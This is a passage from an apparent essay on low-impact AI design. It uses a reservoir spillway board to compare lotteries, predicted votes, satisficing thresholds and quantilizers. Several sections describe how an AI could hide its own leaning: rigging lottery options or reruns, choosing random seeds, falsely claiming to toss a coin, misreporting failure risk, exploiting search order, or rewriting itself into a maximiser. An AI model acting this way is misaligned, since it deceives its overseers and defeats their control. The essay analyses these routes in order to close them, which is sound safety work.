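The best argument for giving authority to a prediction is that it respects the person. A patient who can't speak has no other way to affect her treatment, and following her likely wishes treats her values as the ones that count. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether what is decided for such patients matters more than who decides. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how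 treatment decisions are made.

The medical argument is much weaker for a board that is able to vote. Substituted judgement is meant for people who can't decide for themselves, and board members who have gone home early still can. Even a perfect forecast of an election doesn't put anyone in office, because the winner's authority comes from the voting. The board's authority over the spillway similarly comes from its office and its procedures, which may give the farmers a chance to attend and object. If the AI acts on its forecast instead, the farmers lose any such chance, even if the AI can predict how the board would have responded to their objections.

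The board can authorize the AI in advance to act on a prediction. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that patients could state ahead of time whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide for them. The board could likewise resolve that if nobody can reach its members by eleven at night, the AI should follow the vote it predicts they would cast. The members would then be accountable for choosing that procedure, though they would not have chosen between the fields and the town.

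People could go further and approve the predictions themselves. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a predictor could draft a patient's instructions while she can still correct them. For the reservoir, the AI could draft the board's likely decision for each combination of rainfall and water level, and the members could amend and adopt the drafts in the spring. This would produce a declared rule with the board's own authority, provided the members read the drafts before voting.

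## Choosing at random

An AI that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to open the spillway doesn't have to predict the board's vote or judge the state of the dam. The spillway opens with probability 0.5 whichever way the AI leans, so the AI's influence is 0 bits. The board would have opened it with probability 0.7, so the impact is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A coin weighted 70:30 would reduce the impact to 0, but the AI would then need to know the board's odds, as it does when it samples from a predicted vote. If the AI knows nothing about the board, the fair coin is a cautious choice because its impact can't exceed 0.5, whereas a fixed choice can have an impact of up to 1.

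These figures hold only before the toss. Suppose the coin comes up "closed". Leaving the spillway closed now has an impact of 0.7 and opening it has an impact of 0.3, so an AI that recalculated its penalty would overrule the coin. If it did this every time, the spillway would always open. The toss therefore has to be binding. For example, a device could turn the result directly into a command to the gates.

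### How the AI's leaning can return

A lottery keeps the AI's leaning out of the decision only if the AI has no control over how the lottery runs. In each row below, the AI has one kind of control over a lottery that is otherwise fair.

| What the AI controls | Chance of opening if it leans that way | Chance of opening if it leans towards closed | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
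| The list of options | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.08 bits |
| Whether to toss again, once | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 bits |
| The weights, up to 80:20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 bits |
| Which side of a biased coin means "open" | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.39 bits |

In the second row, an AI that favours opening draws from "full release", "partial release" and "closed". An AI that favours staying closed draws from "full release", "closed until dawn" and "closed until noon". Both lists look reasonable, but the first has two options that release water before midnight and the second has only one.

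In the third row, the AI finds fault with the first toss only when it dislikes the result. Two such excuses raise its influence to 0.46 bits, and three raise it to 0.66 bits. The last row assumes that the coin lands heads 85% of the time and that the AI knows this.

### Lotteries and equal claims

The philosopher John Broome defended lotteries in 1990 as a way of treating people fairly. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) sets out his theory and applies it to software that allocates jobs or medical treatment.

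Broome's argument depends on the idea of a claim, which is a person's entitlement to something on grounds of fairness. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney because they have waited equally long and are alike in every other way that matters. A hospital that gives the kidney to one of them without a lottery overrides the other's claim. If it holds a lottery, the loser has at least had a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim. He thinks a slightly weaker claim should also get a chance, because if fairness requires equal chances for equal claims, it is hard to believe that a claim just short of equal deserves none. He therefore proposes a lottery with odds in proportion to the strength of the claims.

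The farmers and the townspeople also have competing claims to safety from the water, which can't go to everyone. Suppose the town's claim has a strength of 0.9 and the farmers' claim 0.3. The spillway should then open with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, which is close to the board's own odds. But Broome's claims belong to individuals, and whoever decides how to count them largely decides the result. If 2,000 townspeople each have a claim of 0.9 and 40 farmers each have a claim of 0.3, the same formula gives a probability of 1,800 / (1,800 + 12) = 0.993.

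Broome also distinguishes claims from rights, which directly determine what people ought to do. If the farmers have a right not to have their land deliberately flooded, as Quinn's reasoning about rescues might suggest, a lottery would be the wrong way to treat them.

Jain and colleagues add two arguments. One is that predictions about people are uncertain, and a system that always picks the top score treats them as certain. In a standard dataset for predicting income, 95% of people have the same recorded features as both a high earner and a low earner, so no model could reliably tell which of them have high incomes.

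The other argument for choosing at random is that it makes the same people less likely to be rejected everywhere. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software, so one ranking could keep the same applicants out of many jobs. Suppose ten employers can each interview ten people from the same 100 applicants. If they share a ranking, 90 applicants never get an interview. If each employer holds its own lottery with equal odds, the expected number without an interview falls to 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35. The draws must be independent, because employers sharing one random number would all exclude the same people.

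This last argument applies best to a smaller decision at the reservoir. Suppose the board has voted to release water and can send it over either the east fields or the west fields, with equal damage. A fixed rule would flood the same farmers in every storm. With a fair coin, a given farmer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being flooded in ten storms in a row.

### Keeping reasons out

The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries on different grounds, arguing that they exclude every reason for preferring one option, including bad ones such as bribery and prejudice. Because a lottery also excludes good reasons, it makes sense only when those reasons can't settle the choice or when people can't trust the decision maker to use them. The second condition applies to a low-impact AI, since its designers don't know whether its leaning is sound, and a lottery lets them ignore that leaning.

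The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum wants machines to use chance for a related purpose. In *Randomness*, a conversation on the website of the French telecoms company Orange, he discusses a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash and must endanger one person or another. He thinks neither a referendum nor a formula for the best outcome would give its developers an ethically flawless way to settle the choice. A formula also requires somebody to put numbers on human lives. He proposes that the car choose at random. This doesn't undo the harm, but it removes the machine "from the field of ethical judgement" and keeps good and bad as human concepts.

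Grinbaum's aim is close to that of low-impact design, but he thinks it is enough if users believe the choice is random. He reports that the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul disagrees and would accept only irreducible randomness, such as the output of a quantum device. The AI's influence is zero only if the draw is independent of its leaning, which doesn't require a quantum device. Users' belief isn't enough, because an AI that secretly picked its favourite and announced a coin toss would satisfy its users and still have a full bit of influence.

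In the same conversation, Frédéric Serval, who manages data analysis at LEGO, objects that users would have to take the machine's randomness on faith. Grinbaum prefers to call it trust, and concedes that it is hard to maintain. People in France have found random draws for university places unacceptable and even unfair.

### When one option is much worse

The main objection to a fair coin is that it selects the worse option half the time, however bad that option is. Suppose again that opening the spillway does 1 unit of damage and a dam failure does 100. If the dam has a 10% chance of failing on a night when the spillway stays closed, keeping it closed does 10 units of damage on average. Flipping a coin does (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5 units on average, compared with 1 for opening the spillway. Over a thousand such nights, the coin keeps the spillway closed about 500 times, and about 50 dams fail.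 A lottery weighted 9 to 1 in favour of opening still leads to about ten failures.

The impact penalty gives some warning of this. On such a dangerous night, the board might open the spillway with probability 0.99, which would raise the coin's impact from 0.2 to 0.49 but leave the influence at 0 bits.

Defenders of lotteries can reply that an AI should toss a coin only when the options are close. The board could allow a toss when the dam's chance of failing is between 0.5% and 1.5%. Within that range the average damage from the two options differs by at most half a unit, so tossing a coin adds at most a quarter of a unit of average damage per night compared with choosing the better option, which is far less than 4.5 units.

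But somebody has to estimate the chance of failure. If the true figure is 1.4%, an AI that favours opening the spillway can report 1.6% and open it without a coin toss. If the AI reports honestly when it favours keeping the spillway closed, the spillway opens with probability 0.5 instead of 1, which gives the AI 0.31 bits of influence. So the estimate must come from an engineer or an instrument that the AI can't affect.

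A fixed range also creates the sudden cut-off that Broome wanted to avoid. At 1.5% the farmers have an even chance of keeping their fields dry, and at 1.6% they have none. A weighted lottery avoids this only by giving bad options some chance every night, which is worse than a cut-off when the choice could destroy a town.

Closeness is also hard to recognise, because people can feel torn between options that aren't equally good. The economist Steven Levitt set up a website that tossed a virtual coin for people who couldn't make up their minds. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) analyses 22,511 tosses, on questions ranging from dyeing one's hair to leaving a partner. If the options really were equally good, people who made a change because of the toss should have ended up about as happy as those who stayed put because of it. But on important decisions such as leaving a job, the people told to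 make a change were happier six months later than those told not to.

The participants were mostly followers of Levitt's popular work who chose to take part, and they reported their own happiness. The number of completed surveys fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six. But the coin toss was random, so the result is some evidence that people who feel undecided can lean too far towards the status quo. A board that can't decide about the spillway may have the same bias, so its indecision isn't proof that the options are about equally good.

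### How people react to a coin

Most people dislike lotteries for serious decisions, even when they can't find a good reason to prefer one option. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) told 119 Dutch students about an old woman and the young man who had caused the crash that injured them both. Both needed the only free intensive care bed. Of the students asked to judge the arguments, 59% thought the two sides equally strong. Of those asked what to do, only 17% chose a coin toss. When two patients needed one kidney, the figures were 53% and 26%. For a choice between a play and a concert, 42% called the arguments equal and 52% accepted a coin toss.

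Keren and Teigen found that people were about as willing to toss a coin when the loser would certainly die as when the loser might survive. In the original version, 31% chose the coin. In another version, a second, older intensive care unit gave the loser a 40% chance of surviving, against 80% for the winner, and 29% chose the coin. The townspeople would probably not find a coin more acceptable just because the dam might hold.

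Wording had a much larger effect. In another version, 30% would "toss a coin" for the bed, 67% would "use a random device" and 78% would give both patients "an equal chance". People seem to approve of equal chances but dislike tossing a coin to provide them. This makes more favourable reports hard to interpret. Erdélyi, Erdélyi and Estivill-Castro (2021) argue that AI may have to act randomly to be trustworthy and that society seems to accept this. People who accept random AI in general might still object when a machine tosses a coin to decide about their own fields.

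People accept a coin toss more readily when they suspect bias, as Stone's argument would predict. Students in the kidney case rated a coin toss 3.7 out of 10 for acceptability on average, but 5.5 when they learned that the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients. Farmers who suspected that an AI's supplier favoured the town might likewise prefer a lottery to the AI's judgement. However, these were small studies of students imagining a hospital, so they are weak evidence of how strongly real farmers would feel.

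People who choose to flip a coin don't always think the options are equal. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021) asked two groups which of two patients should get a kidney, and let only one group answer "flip a coin". That group chose the coin in about 30% of its 930 answers. If its members had chosen the coin only when they thought the patients were equal, splitting those answers evenly between the patients should have reproduced the other group's results. But after the split, the more popular patients had 77% of the votes, compared with 83% in the group that had to choose.

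When two patients were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose between them overwhelmingly picked the one who drank less. Most people preferred to flip a coin when that was an option.

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to the choices of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The best fit was indecision between similar options for 29 of them, and indecision between two attractive options for 22. For 11, the best fit was that they flipped when one option was much better, which is hard to make sense of. They suggest that people sometimes use a coin to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps the responsibility for it. A board that tells an AI "you decide" may have the same motive, so this is weak evidence that the board considers the options equal.

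People also don't always follow a coin they have tossed. Two months after Levitt's tosses, people whose coin had come up for a change were 24.9 percentage points more likely to have made one. The effect on important decisions was about a third as large as on less important ones. These estimates are probably too high, because people who followed the coin were more likely to answer the survey. A board that tossed a coin and then voted would probably often vote against the result, so the board would still be making the decision.

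### Why a language model can't toss the coin itself

An AI built on a language model may not be able to run a fair lottery by naming a side itself. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose heads or tails at random 200 times in separate calls. It answered "heads" 85% of the time, and when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, it picked 7 in 97% of calls.

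Their test of weighted choices used the same 70:30 odds as the reservoir example. GPT-4o had to give answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B otherwise, but it gave A all 200 times. When the researchers swapped the odds, it switched to B. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 0.7 and 0.3. A reservoir AI with this fault would open the spillway every night while describing its policy as a 70:30 lottery, and its impact would be 0.3 instead of 0.

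Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They measured how far models' choices departed from the target odds, on a scale from 0 to 1. In three families of smaller models, the average was about 0.2 before this training and between 0.34 and 0.54 after it. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step hardly helped, because the model still had to come up with a random number. Users couldn't fix the problem by raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more varied, because some targets required a value of about 17 and the maximum is 2.

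Newer models have the same weakness as GPT-4o. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions, one of which was a 70:30 choice. Ten of the models failed all 15 tests when each of the 1,000 values came from a separate request. When a model produced all 1,000 values in one reply, it could see its earlier answers and correct for them, but the median model still passed only 7% of the tests and the best passed 40%. A model could fail without being as lopsided as GPT-4o, because with 1,000 samples a bias of about four percentage points is enough to fail the 70:30 test.

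The bias can also change with the language of the request. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the model Kimi-k2.5 tossed a nearly fair coin in English but lost all randomness in Chinese. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Guo and colleagues that found a similar weakness in rock-paper-scissors, where 20 models systematically departed from the even mix that the game requires.

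A habit of saying "heads" doesn't by itself give the AI influence, because the habit may be unrelated to the spillway. It does give the AI influence if the AI also chooses which side means "open", as in the last row of the table above. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a more direct problem when models had to choose between social groups, such as men and women. Some models claimed to choose at random, but most of those favoured a particular group. A model could similarly follow its leaning about the spillway while claiming to choose at random.

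Some techniques reduce the bias, but they may need randomness from outside the model. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 technique that needs a random number as input and has the model accept or reject proposed samples. Zhao and colleagues conclude that applications requiring reliable odds need external tools. Developers usually have the model write a short program that calls a random-number generator.

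A program gives better odds, but it doesn't stop an AI from running the generator several times and reporting the result it likes. Serval points out in his conversation with Grinbaum that a computer produces the same pseudo-random sequence whenever it runs the same code. An AI that chose the starting value could therefore work out the result beforehand. Nobody could detect this from the result, because a single "open" looks the same whether or not the draw was fair.

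The board needs a source of randomness that the AI can't predict or repeat, and that other people can check. It could announce at eight in the evening that the decision will be "open" if the last digit of a public lottery number drawn at nine is 0 to 4, and "closed" if it is 5 to 9. This fixes the options, the odds and the meaning of each result before anyone knows the number, and there is only one draw. The farmers can look up the number themselves.

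### Who answers for the draw

A fair draw fails the choice test because no person has chosen between the fields and the town. It also fails the reasons test because there is no reason for the particular result, whereas an AI that decides on its own judgement may have reasons that nobody can recover. The board can tell a farmer why it held a lottery and why it set the odds at 50:50, but it can't tell her why her fields flooded and the town didn't have to take the risk.

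Courts have rejected this kind of explanation. Keren and Teigen recount that the Michigan Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a judge who had tossed a coin to settle where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. Another judge, in New York City, was censured for tossing a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail for a defendant. His critics objected that he had given up reasoning, which was his job, not that the sentence was wrong.

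Whoever authorised the lottery therefore has to answer for using one. If the board adopted the procedure in the spring, its members can explain why they thought the claims were close enough to settle by lottery, and the farmers can demand their resignation if the claims were nowhere near close. If the board just said "you decide" and the AI chose to toss a coin, nobody on the board authorised a lottery. The members can answer for handing over the decision, and the supplier can answer for building an AI that responds by tossing a coin.

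A board might hope that people will blame chance instead. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, players who delegated to a die escaped some punishment, though less than those who delegated to a person. The farmers would have good reason to be stricter, because a board that flips a coin knows the odds exactly. If it allows a 50% chance of leaving the gates closed on a night when the dam is likely to fail, its members have knowingly accepted that risk, even if the coin comes up "open".

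## Choosing any option that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people and firms choose when they lack the time or information to compare every option. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above a price she set beforehand, even though a better one might come later.

An AI that satisfices needs a threshold, an order in which to examine the options, and a stopping rule, which is normally to take the first option that passes. The order can therefore determine which option it chooses. A maximiser compares every option, so the order affects its choice only when two options tie for best.

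### When both options pass

Suppose the board will accept any option that does at most 2 units of damage on average. As before, opening the spillway does 1 unit and a dam failure does 100. If the dam has a 0.5% chance of failing while the spillway stays closed, keeping it closed does 0.5 units on average. Both options pass, so the threshold has settled nothing, and something else has to break the tie:

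| How the AI picks between two acceptable options | Impact | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| It follows its leaning | 0.3 or 0.7 | 1 bit |
| It follows the board's published order, "open, then closed" | 0.3 | 0 bits |
| It follows the board's published order, "closed, then open" | 0.7 | 0 bits |
| It takes the option with less impact | 0.3 | 0 bits, if it estimates the board's odds honestly |
| It follows a fair coin that it doesn't control | 0.2 | 0 bits |

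An AI can act on its own preference without appearing to, by examining its favourite option first and then reporting truthfully that it took the first one that passed. The board therefore has to publish the search order as well as the threshold.

A stricter threshold produces fewer ties. Suppose opening the spillway passes every night, while keeping it closed passes only when the dam is safe enough. If the AI follows its leaning whenever both options pass, it has 0.76 bits of influence when both pass on 90% of nights, 0.31 bits at 50% and 0.05 bits at 10%. But if the board lowers the limit below 1 unit, opening never passes, and on dangerous nights neither option does. If the AI then picks the less damaging option, it is maximising on the nights when the most is at stake. The board has to decide in advance what happens when every option fails. For instance, the AI could return the choice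 to the board.

A threshold can also permit pointless harm. On a dry night when the dam is in no danger, opening the spillway still does only 1 unit of damage, so an AI whose options are in the order "open, then closed" would flood the fields for nothing. Chappell (2017) discusses a similar fault in moral theories that require only good enough results. A simple theory of this kind permits a person to go out of her way to prevent a better outcome and bring about a merely adequate one. Chappell calls this absurd and argues that a theory has to incorporate satisficing more carefully.

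The order "closed, then open" avoids the problem, because the AI then opens the spillway only when keeping it closed would do more than 2 units of damage on average. This happens when the chance of failure is above 2%, so the policy amounts to a declared rule of "open if the risk exceeds 2%". A board alarmed by a 2% chance of losing the dam should limit that chance directly, since a limit on average damage hides it.

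### Whether a satisficer becomes a maximiser

An AI with a modest target may still use drastic means to reach it, as Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His example is an AI that needs an expected total of nine paperclips, so a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. If the AI can rewrite itself, it could become a paperclip maximiser. In general, a maximiser will make at least as many paperclips on average as a satisficer in the same position, so the rewrite should reach any target that the satisficer could have reached. If planning is hard and rewriting is simple, the rewrite is also the easier way to get there. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

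The argument shows that the rule permits extreme plans, but not that it requires them. If an ordinary plan yields nine paperclips, both it and the rewrite are good enough, and extra paperclips add no value, so the AI has no reason to prefer the rewrite. Its choice depends on its search order and how it breaks ties, as in the reservoir example.

In one game-show example, a contestant needs an expected nine paperclips and tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, he gives her ten. A satisficer who decides one step at a time would accept the nine, so her average before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would wait for the ten and average nine. The contestant could reach her target by becoming a maximiser before the toss, but she only needs to plan ahead and resolve to refuse the first offer.

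Armstrong later shifted his emphasis in *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, a 2015 post in which he wrote that the real problem is that nobody has defined what a satisficer will do. His example is an AI that can reach its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could also have the universe turned into cream cheese and then press the button. People expect a satisficer to do the minimum required, but designers have to build that in separately.

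An impact penalty is one way to build it in, because the cream cheese would greatly increase R. However, the AI that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed maximises a score with a ceiling, so it isn't itself a satisficer. Without the penalty, it might count its paperclips endlessly to become slightly surer that it had enough.

### Quantilizers

Designers can also limit how unusual the AI's choices are. *New paper* (2015) describes an agent called a quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the piece. The agent starts from a *base distribution*, a trusted set of probabilities for the available actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the total probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their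 base probabilities.

Suppose the spillway gates allow five release sizes, measured in cubic metres per second. A board without an AI would choose among them with the base probabilities below. The AI scores each release by how well it protects the dam.

| Release | Base probability | AI's score | Probability with q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.25 |
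| 20 | 0.30 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 2 | 0 |

The two best releases account for 0.15 of the base probability, so the quantilizer takes the other 0.05 from the third. It then divides each share by 0.2 so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose a release of 200 would wash away a road bridge, which the score doesn't count. A maximiser would choose that release every time. The quantilizer would choose it 5% of the time, five times as often as the board would.

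With q = 0.2, no action can become more than five times as likely as it was. Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a, and c(a) for its cost, which nobody needs to know but which can't be negative. The quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction with probability at most γ(a)/q and never takes any other, so

expected cost ≤ sum over the top fraction of c(a) × γ(a)/q ≤ (1/q) × sum over all actions of c(a) × γ(a)

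The second step holds because the actions outside the top fraction have costs of zero or more, so including them can't lower the sum. The last sum is the expected cost of following the base distribution, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times as large. For a disaster, let c(a) be the chance that action a causes it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 under the base distribution, it is at most 1 in 1,000 under a quantilizer with q = 0.1. It reaches that figure only if all the risk lies in the best-scoring tenth.

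*When to use quantilization* explains that Taylor also proved no other rule gets a better average score with the same protection. If a rule took any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, all the hidden cost might come from that one action, and the bound would fail. An agent therefore does best by taking the highest-scoring actions as often as this limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

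A threshold based on scores, such as "anything within 10% of the best", has no such guarantee even if the AI picks at random from the options that pass, because all of those options might be rare and dangerous.

MIRI can also use the bound to answer Armstrong's argument. If people would build a maximiser in response to a task only one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most one time in 100,000. But the one-in-a-million figure depends on whose behaviour the base distribution describes. If it describes boards that regularly hand their decisions to an AI, delegating to a maximiser might not be unusual.

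### A choice between two ordinary options

The bound protects people from rare actions, but opening the spillway and leaving it closed are both common. Suppose the base distribution is the board's own odds and the AI's leaning determines which option ranks first:

| q | Chance of opening if the AI leans that way | Chance of opening if it leans towards closed | Average impact | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
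| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.01 bits |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.26 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.40 bits |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

When q is 0.3 or less, the AI's preferred option fills the whole top fraction, so the AI's preference decides the outcome. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would be very unlikely to do anything bizarre, but it would have as much influence over the spillway as an AI that openly decides. Its influence is low only when q is close to 1, and then it does little more than imitate the board by sampling from the board's predicted vote.

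### Where the bound fails

Ten times a small risk may be acceptable, but the risk in the base distribution isn't always small. If the board's own habits led to a disaster on one night in twenty, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause one on half of all nights without breaking the bound. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad results. The benefits may make up for the harm in the base distribution, but a quantilizer can multiply the harm without keeping the benefits.

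*When to use quantilization* explains why the benefits can disappear. The guarantee assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only make things worse. Suppose some of the board's usual plans include a phone call to warn a campsite below the dam, but the score doesn't count the call. The quantilizer may then drop every plan that includes it. If the unscored effects could be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution (q = 1) gives any guarantee. Imitation is also better when the options have nearly equal scores, because a smaller q then adds risk for almost no gain.

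Repeated choices cause a different failure. Suppose the board makes the largest possible release on one night in ten, independently of other nights, and three such releases in a row would wear away the channel and destroy the dam. Over any given three nights, the board has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks the largest release first every night is certain to do it. On each night it makes the release ten times as likely as the board would, which is within its limit, but it makes three in a row a thousand times as likely. The same thing could happen on a single night if three dams on one river each had their own quantilizer.

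The AI could instead rank whole three-night plans and sample once from the top tenth, which would bring the factor back down to ten. It would then have to accept lower scores on some nights. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to long series of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the policy, but it assumes that the harms are independent. That assumption would be reasonable if each release damaged a different field. It doesn't hold for the channel, where the harm comes from the combination of releases.

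Designers might also discard the very highest scores, which would remove the release of 200 from the example above. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* accepts this for simple tasks such as stacking blocks, if most of the danger lies in extreme cases. It adds that quantilizers are poorly suited to ambitious tasks anyway. An AI meant to cure cancer has to do something people hardly ever do, and a base distribution of human actions makes that unlikely.

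### Targets with an upper limit

A satisficer sets a minimum but no maximum, so the most extreme plan passes if any plan does. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) proposes adding an upper limit. It gives the agent an *aspiration set*, a range of acceptable average results on one or more measures. For example, an agent required to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each would fail if it bought a thousand.

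The agent uses a model of its surroundings to calculate which average results it can still achieve from each situation. At every step it picks one action freely. If that action would take the average out of the acceptable range, the agent chooses at random between it and a counteracting action. It sets the odds to make the free choice as likely as possible while keeping the average in range. After acting, it works out a new range for the situation it has reached and repeats the process. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always meets an achievable target on average if its model is correct and finite and no situation can occur twice.

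Suppose the reservoir's board wants an average release of between 25 and 35 cubic metres a second, and the AI's free choice is to release nothing. It can offset this with a release of 60. If it releases 60 with probability 0.42 and nothing otherwise, the average is about 25. This satisfies the board's instruction, which covers only the average, even though no single release is between 25 and 35. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the results vary less.

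Their method can also use the probability of an event as a measure, which suits a low-impact AI better. The board could require the spillway to open with a probability between 0.65 and 0.75. Even if the AI chose whichever end of that range it preferred, its impact would be 0.05 and its influence 0.01 bits. Somebody would first have to know that the board's own probability of opening the spillway was about 0.7, and the AI must not control the random draw.

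The AI's leaning can influence its free choice at each step, but designers can use that freedom to make the agent safer instead. Dima and colleagues suggest steering the agent away from situations in which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether on purpose or through a fault, and keeping it close to a default policy learned from people. They advise against maximising any of these criteria, since that would bring back the kind of optimising they want to avoid. Instead, they suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely. Their experiments mostly tested how quickly the algorithm finds the reference plans it needs in small random environments, so they aren't evidence that such an agent would be safer in practice.

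### Whether language models keep to a bounded goal

A board that uses a language model can't set an aspiration set or a value of q inside the model. The board would probably write the limits into an instruction, which the model might not follow.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested the common assumption that language models are safer than agents trained to pursue a reward because they only predict the next piece of text. It used simple control tasks that run for many steps. Some tasks required homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature, so that too much is as bad as too little. Other tasks had several such targets at once, or goals without an upper limit that the model had to balance against each other.

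In *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that models slid into runaway maximising. The models went wrong at different points in a run, but their behaviour afterwards usually followed a typical pattern. The cause is still unclear. A follow-up, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, sets out a plan to find out when, why and how models go from balancing several goals, or keeping to a bounded one, to maximising a single quantity without limit.

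A reservoir AI with this fault might hold the water between two marks for weeks and then keep lowering it. The tests used simplified, artificial situations, so they show that this can happen but are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a real control room. Newer models may also do better. A model has less opportunity to drift in a single spillway decision than in a winter of gate adjustments. For the longer job, the board would be wise to build the limits into the gate controls so that the model can't exceed them.

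### Who answers for the threshold

Whoever sets a threshold is responsible for the outcomes it allows. If the AI leaves the spillway closed one night at a 1.5% risk, within the 2-unit limit, and the dam fails, the board's members have to explain why they found that risk acceptable. With a quantilizer, the person who chose q = 0.1 has accepted up to ten times the risk of the base distribution. Responsibility for the base distribution may be harder to assign. A supplier might compile it from the records of hundreds of boards that never meant their habits to become a standard, so the supplier would have to answer for using them.

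An AI may pick among acceptable options without any person having made the choice. On the night with a 0.5% risk, keeping the spillway closed would have done half as much damage on average as opening it. If the AI opens it anyway, a farmer whose fields flood can learn that opening was good enough. That explains why the AI was allowed to open the spillway, but not why it did. If the AI followed its leaning, or a ranking that nobody published, no person chose between the two options and nobody can tell her why it chose opening. If the board published the ranking, she can ask its members why they put opening first.

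A board could also avoid blame by setting the threshold so loosely that every option passes, letting the AI choose, and then pointing out that the AI stayed within approved limits. This resembles the profit dial in the die-rolling experiments, where people got the result they wanted without having to ask for it explicitly. An inquiry should therefore find out how often both options passed. If both passed on nearly every night, the board had in effect left the decision to the AI.

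To check a particular night, investigators would need a record of every option the AI examined, each option's score and the search order. They could then rerun the case with the order reversed. If the AI picks the other option, the search order decided the outcome rather than the threshold, and they should ask who set that order.

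## Ordering the policies, and the case for simply deciding

An AI doesn't have to pick just one of the six policies. It can refuse to choose, hand the choice back, wait for an answer, and fall back on a default if none comes. A board could adopt this as a procedure with four steps:

1. **Ask.** As soon as the handover arrives, the AI tells every member that the decision is theirs again, when they must vote, and what will happen if they don't.
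2. **Wait.** The AI does nothing irreversible until a deadline that the board fixed beforehand.
3. **Take the default.** If no vote has arrived by then, the AI carries out the option that the board declared for this case.
4. **Report.** The AI records whom it contacted and when, who answered, what it did, and how long people have to reverse it.

Imitation, lotteries and thresholds can be used only at the third step. The board might declare "follow our predicted vote", "use tonight's public lottery number" or "open if heavy rain is forecast". The board should write the default itself, because whoever sets it gains bargaining power.

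### From eight o'clock to midnight

Suppose the gates take an hour to move, so the AI can wait until eleven. In each hour of trying, it has a 50% chance of reaching enough members for a vote, and they then vote as they would have without the AI. If r is the chance of a vote before eleven, the impact is (1 − r) times the impact of the default alone.

| When the board hands over the decision | Chance of a vote by eleven | Impact if the default is "open" | Impact if the default is "closed" |
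|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | 0.875 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 9 p.m. | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 10 p.m. | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 11 p.m. | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The influence is 0 bits in every row, provided the AI's leaning can't affect the deadline, the list of people to contact, or the default. Suppose the AI may decide when to stop waiting, the default is "open", and the handover comes at eight. If it favours opening, it can stop at once, and the spillway opens for certain. If it favours keeping the spillway closed, it can wait until eleven, which lowers the probability of opening to 0.74. Choosing when to stop gives the AI 0.15 bits of influence.

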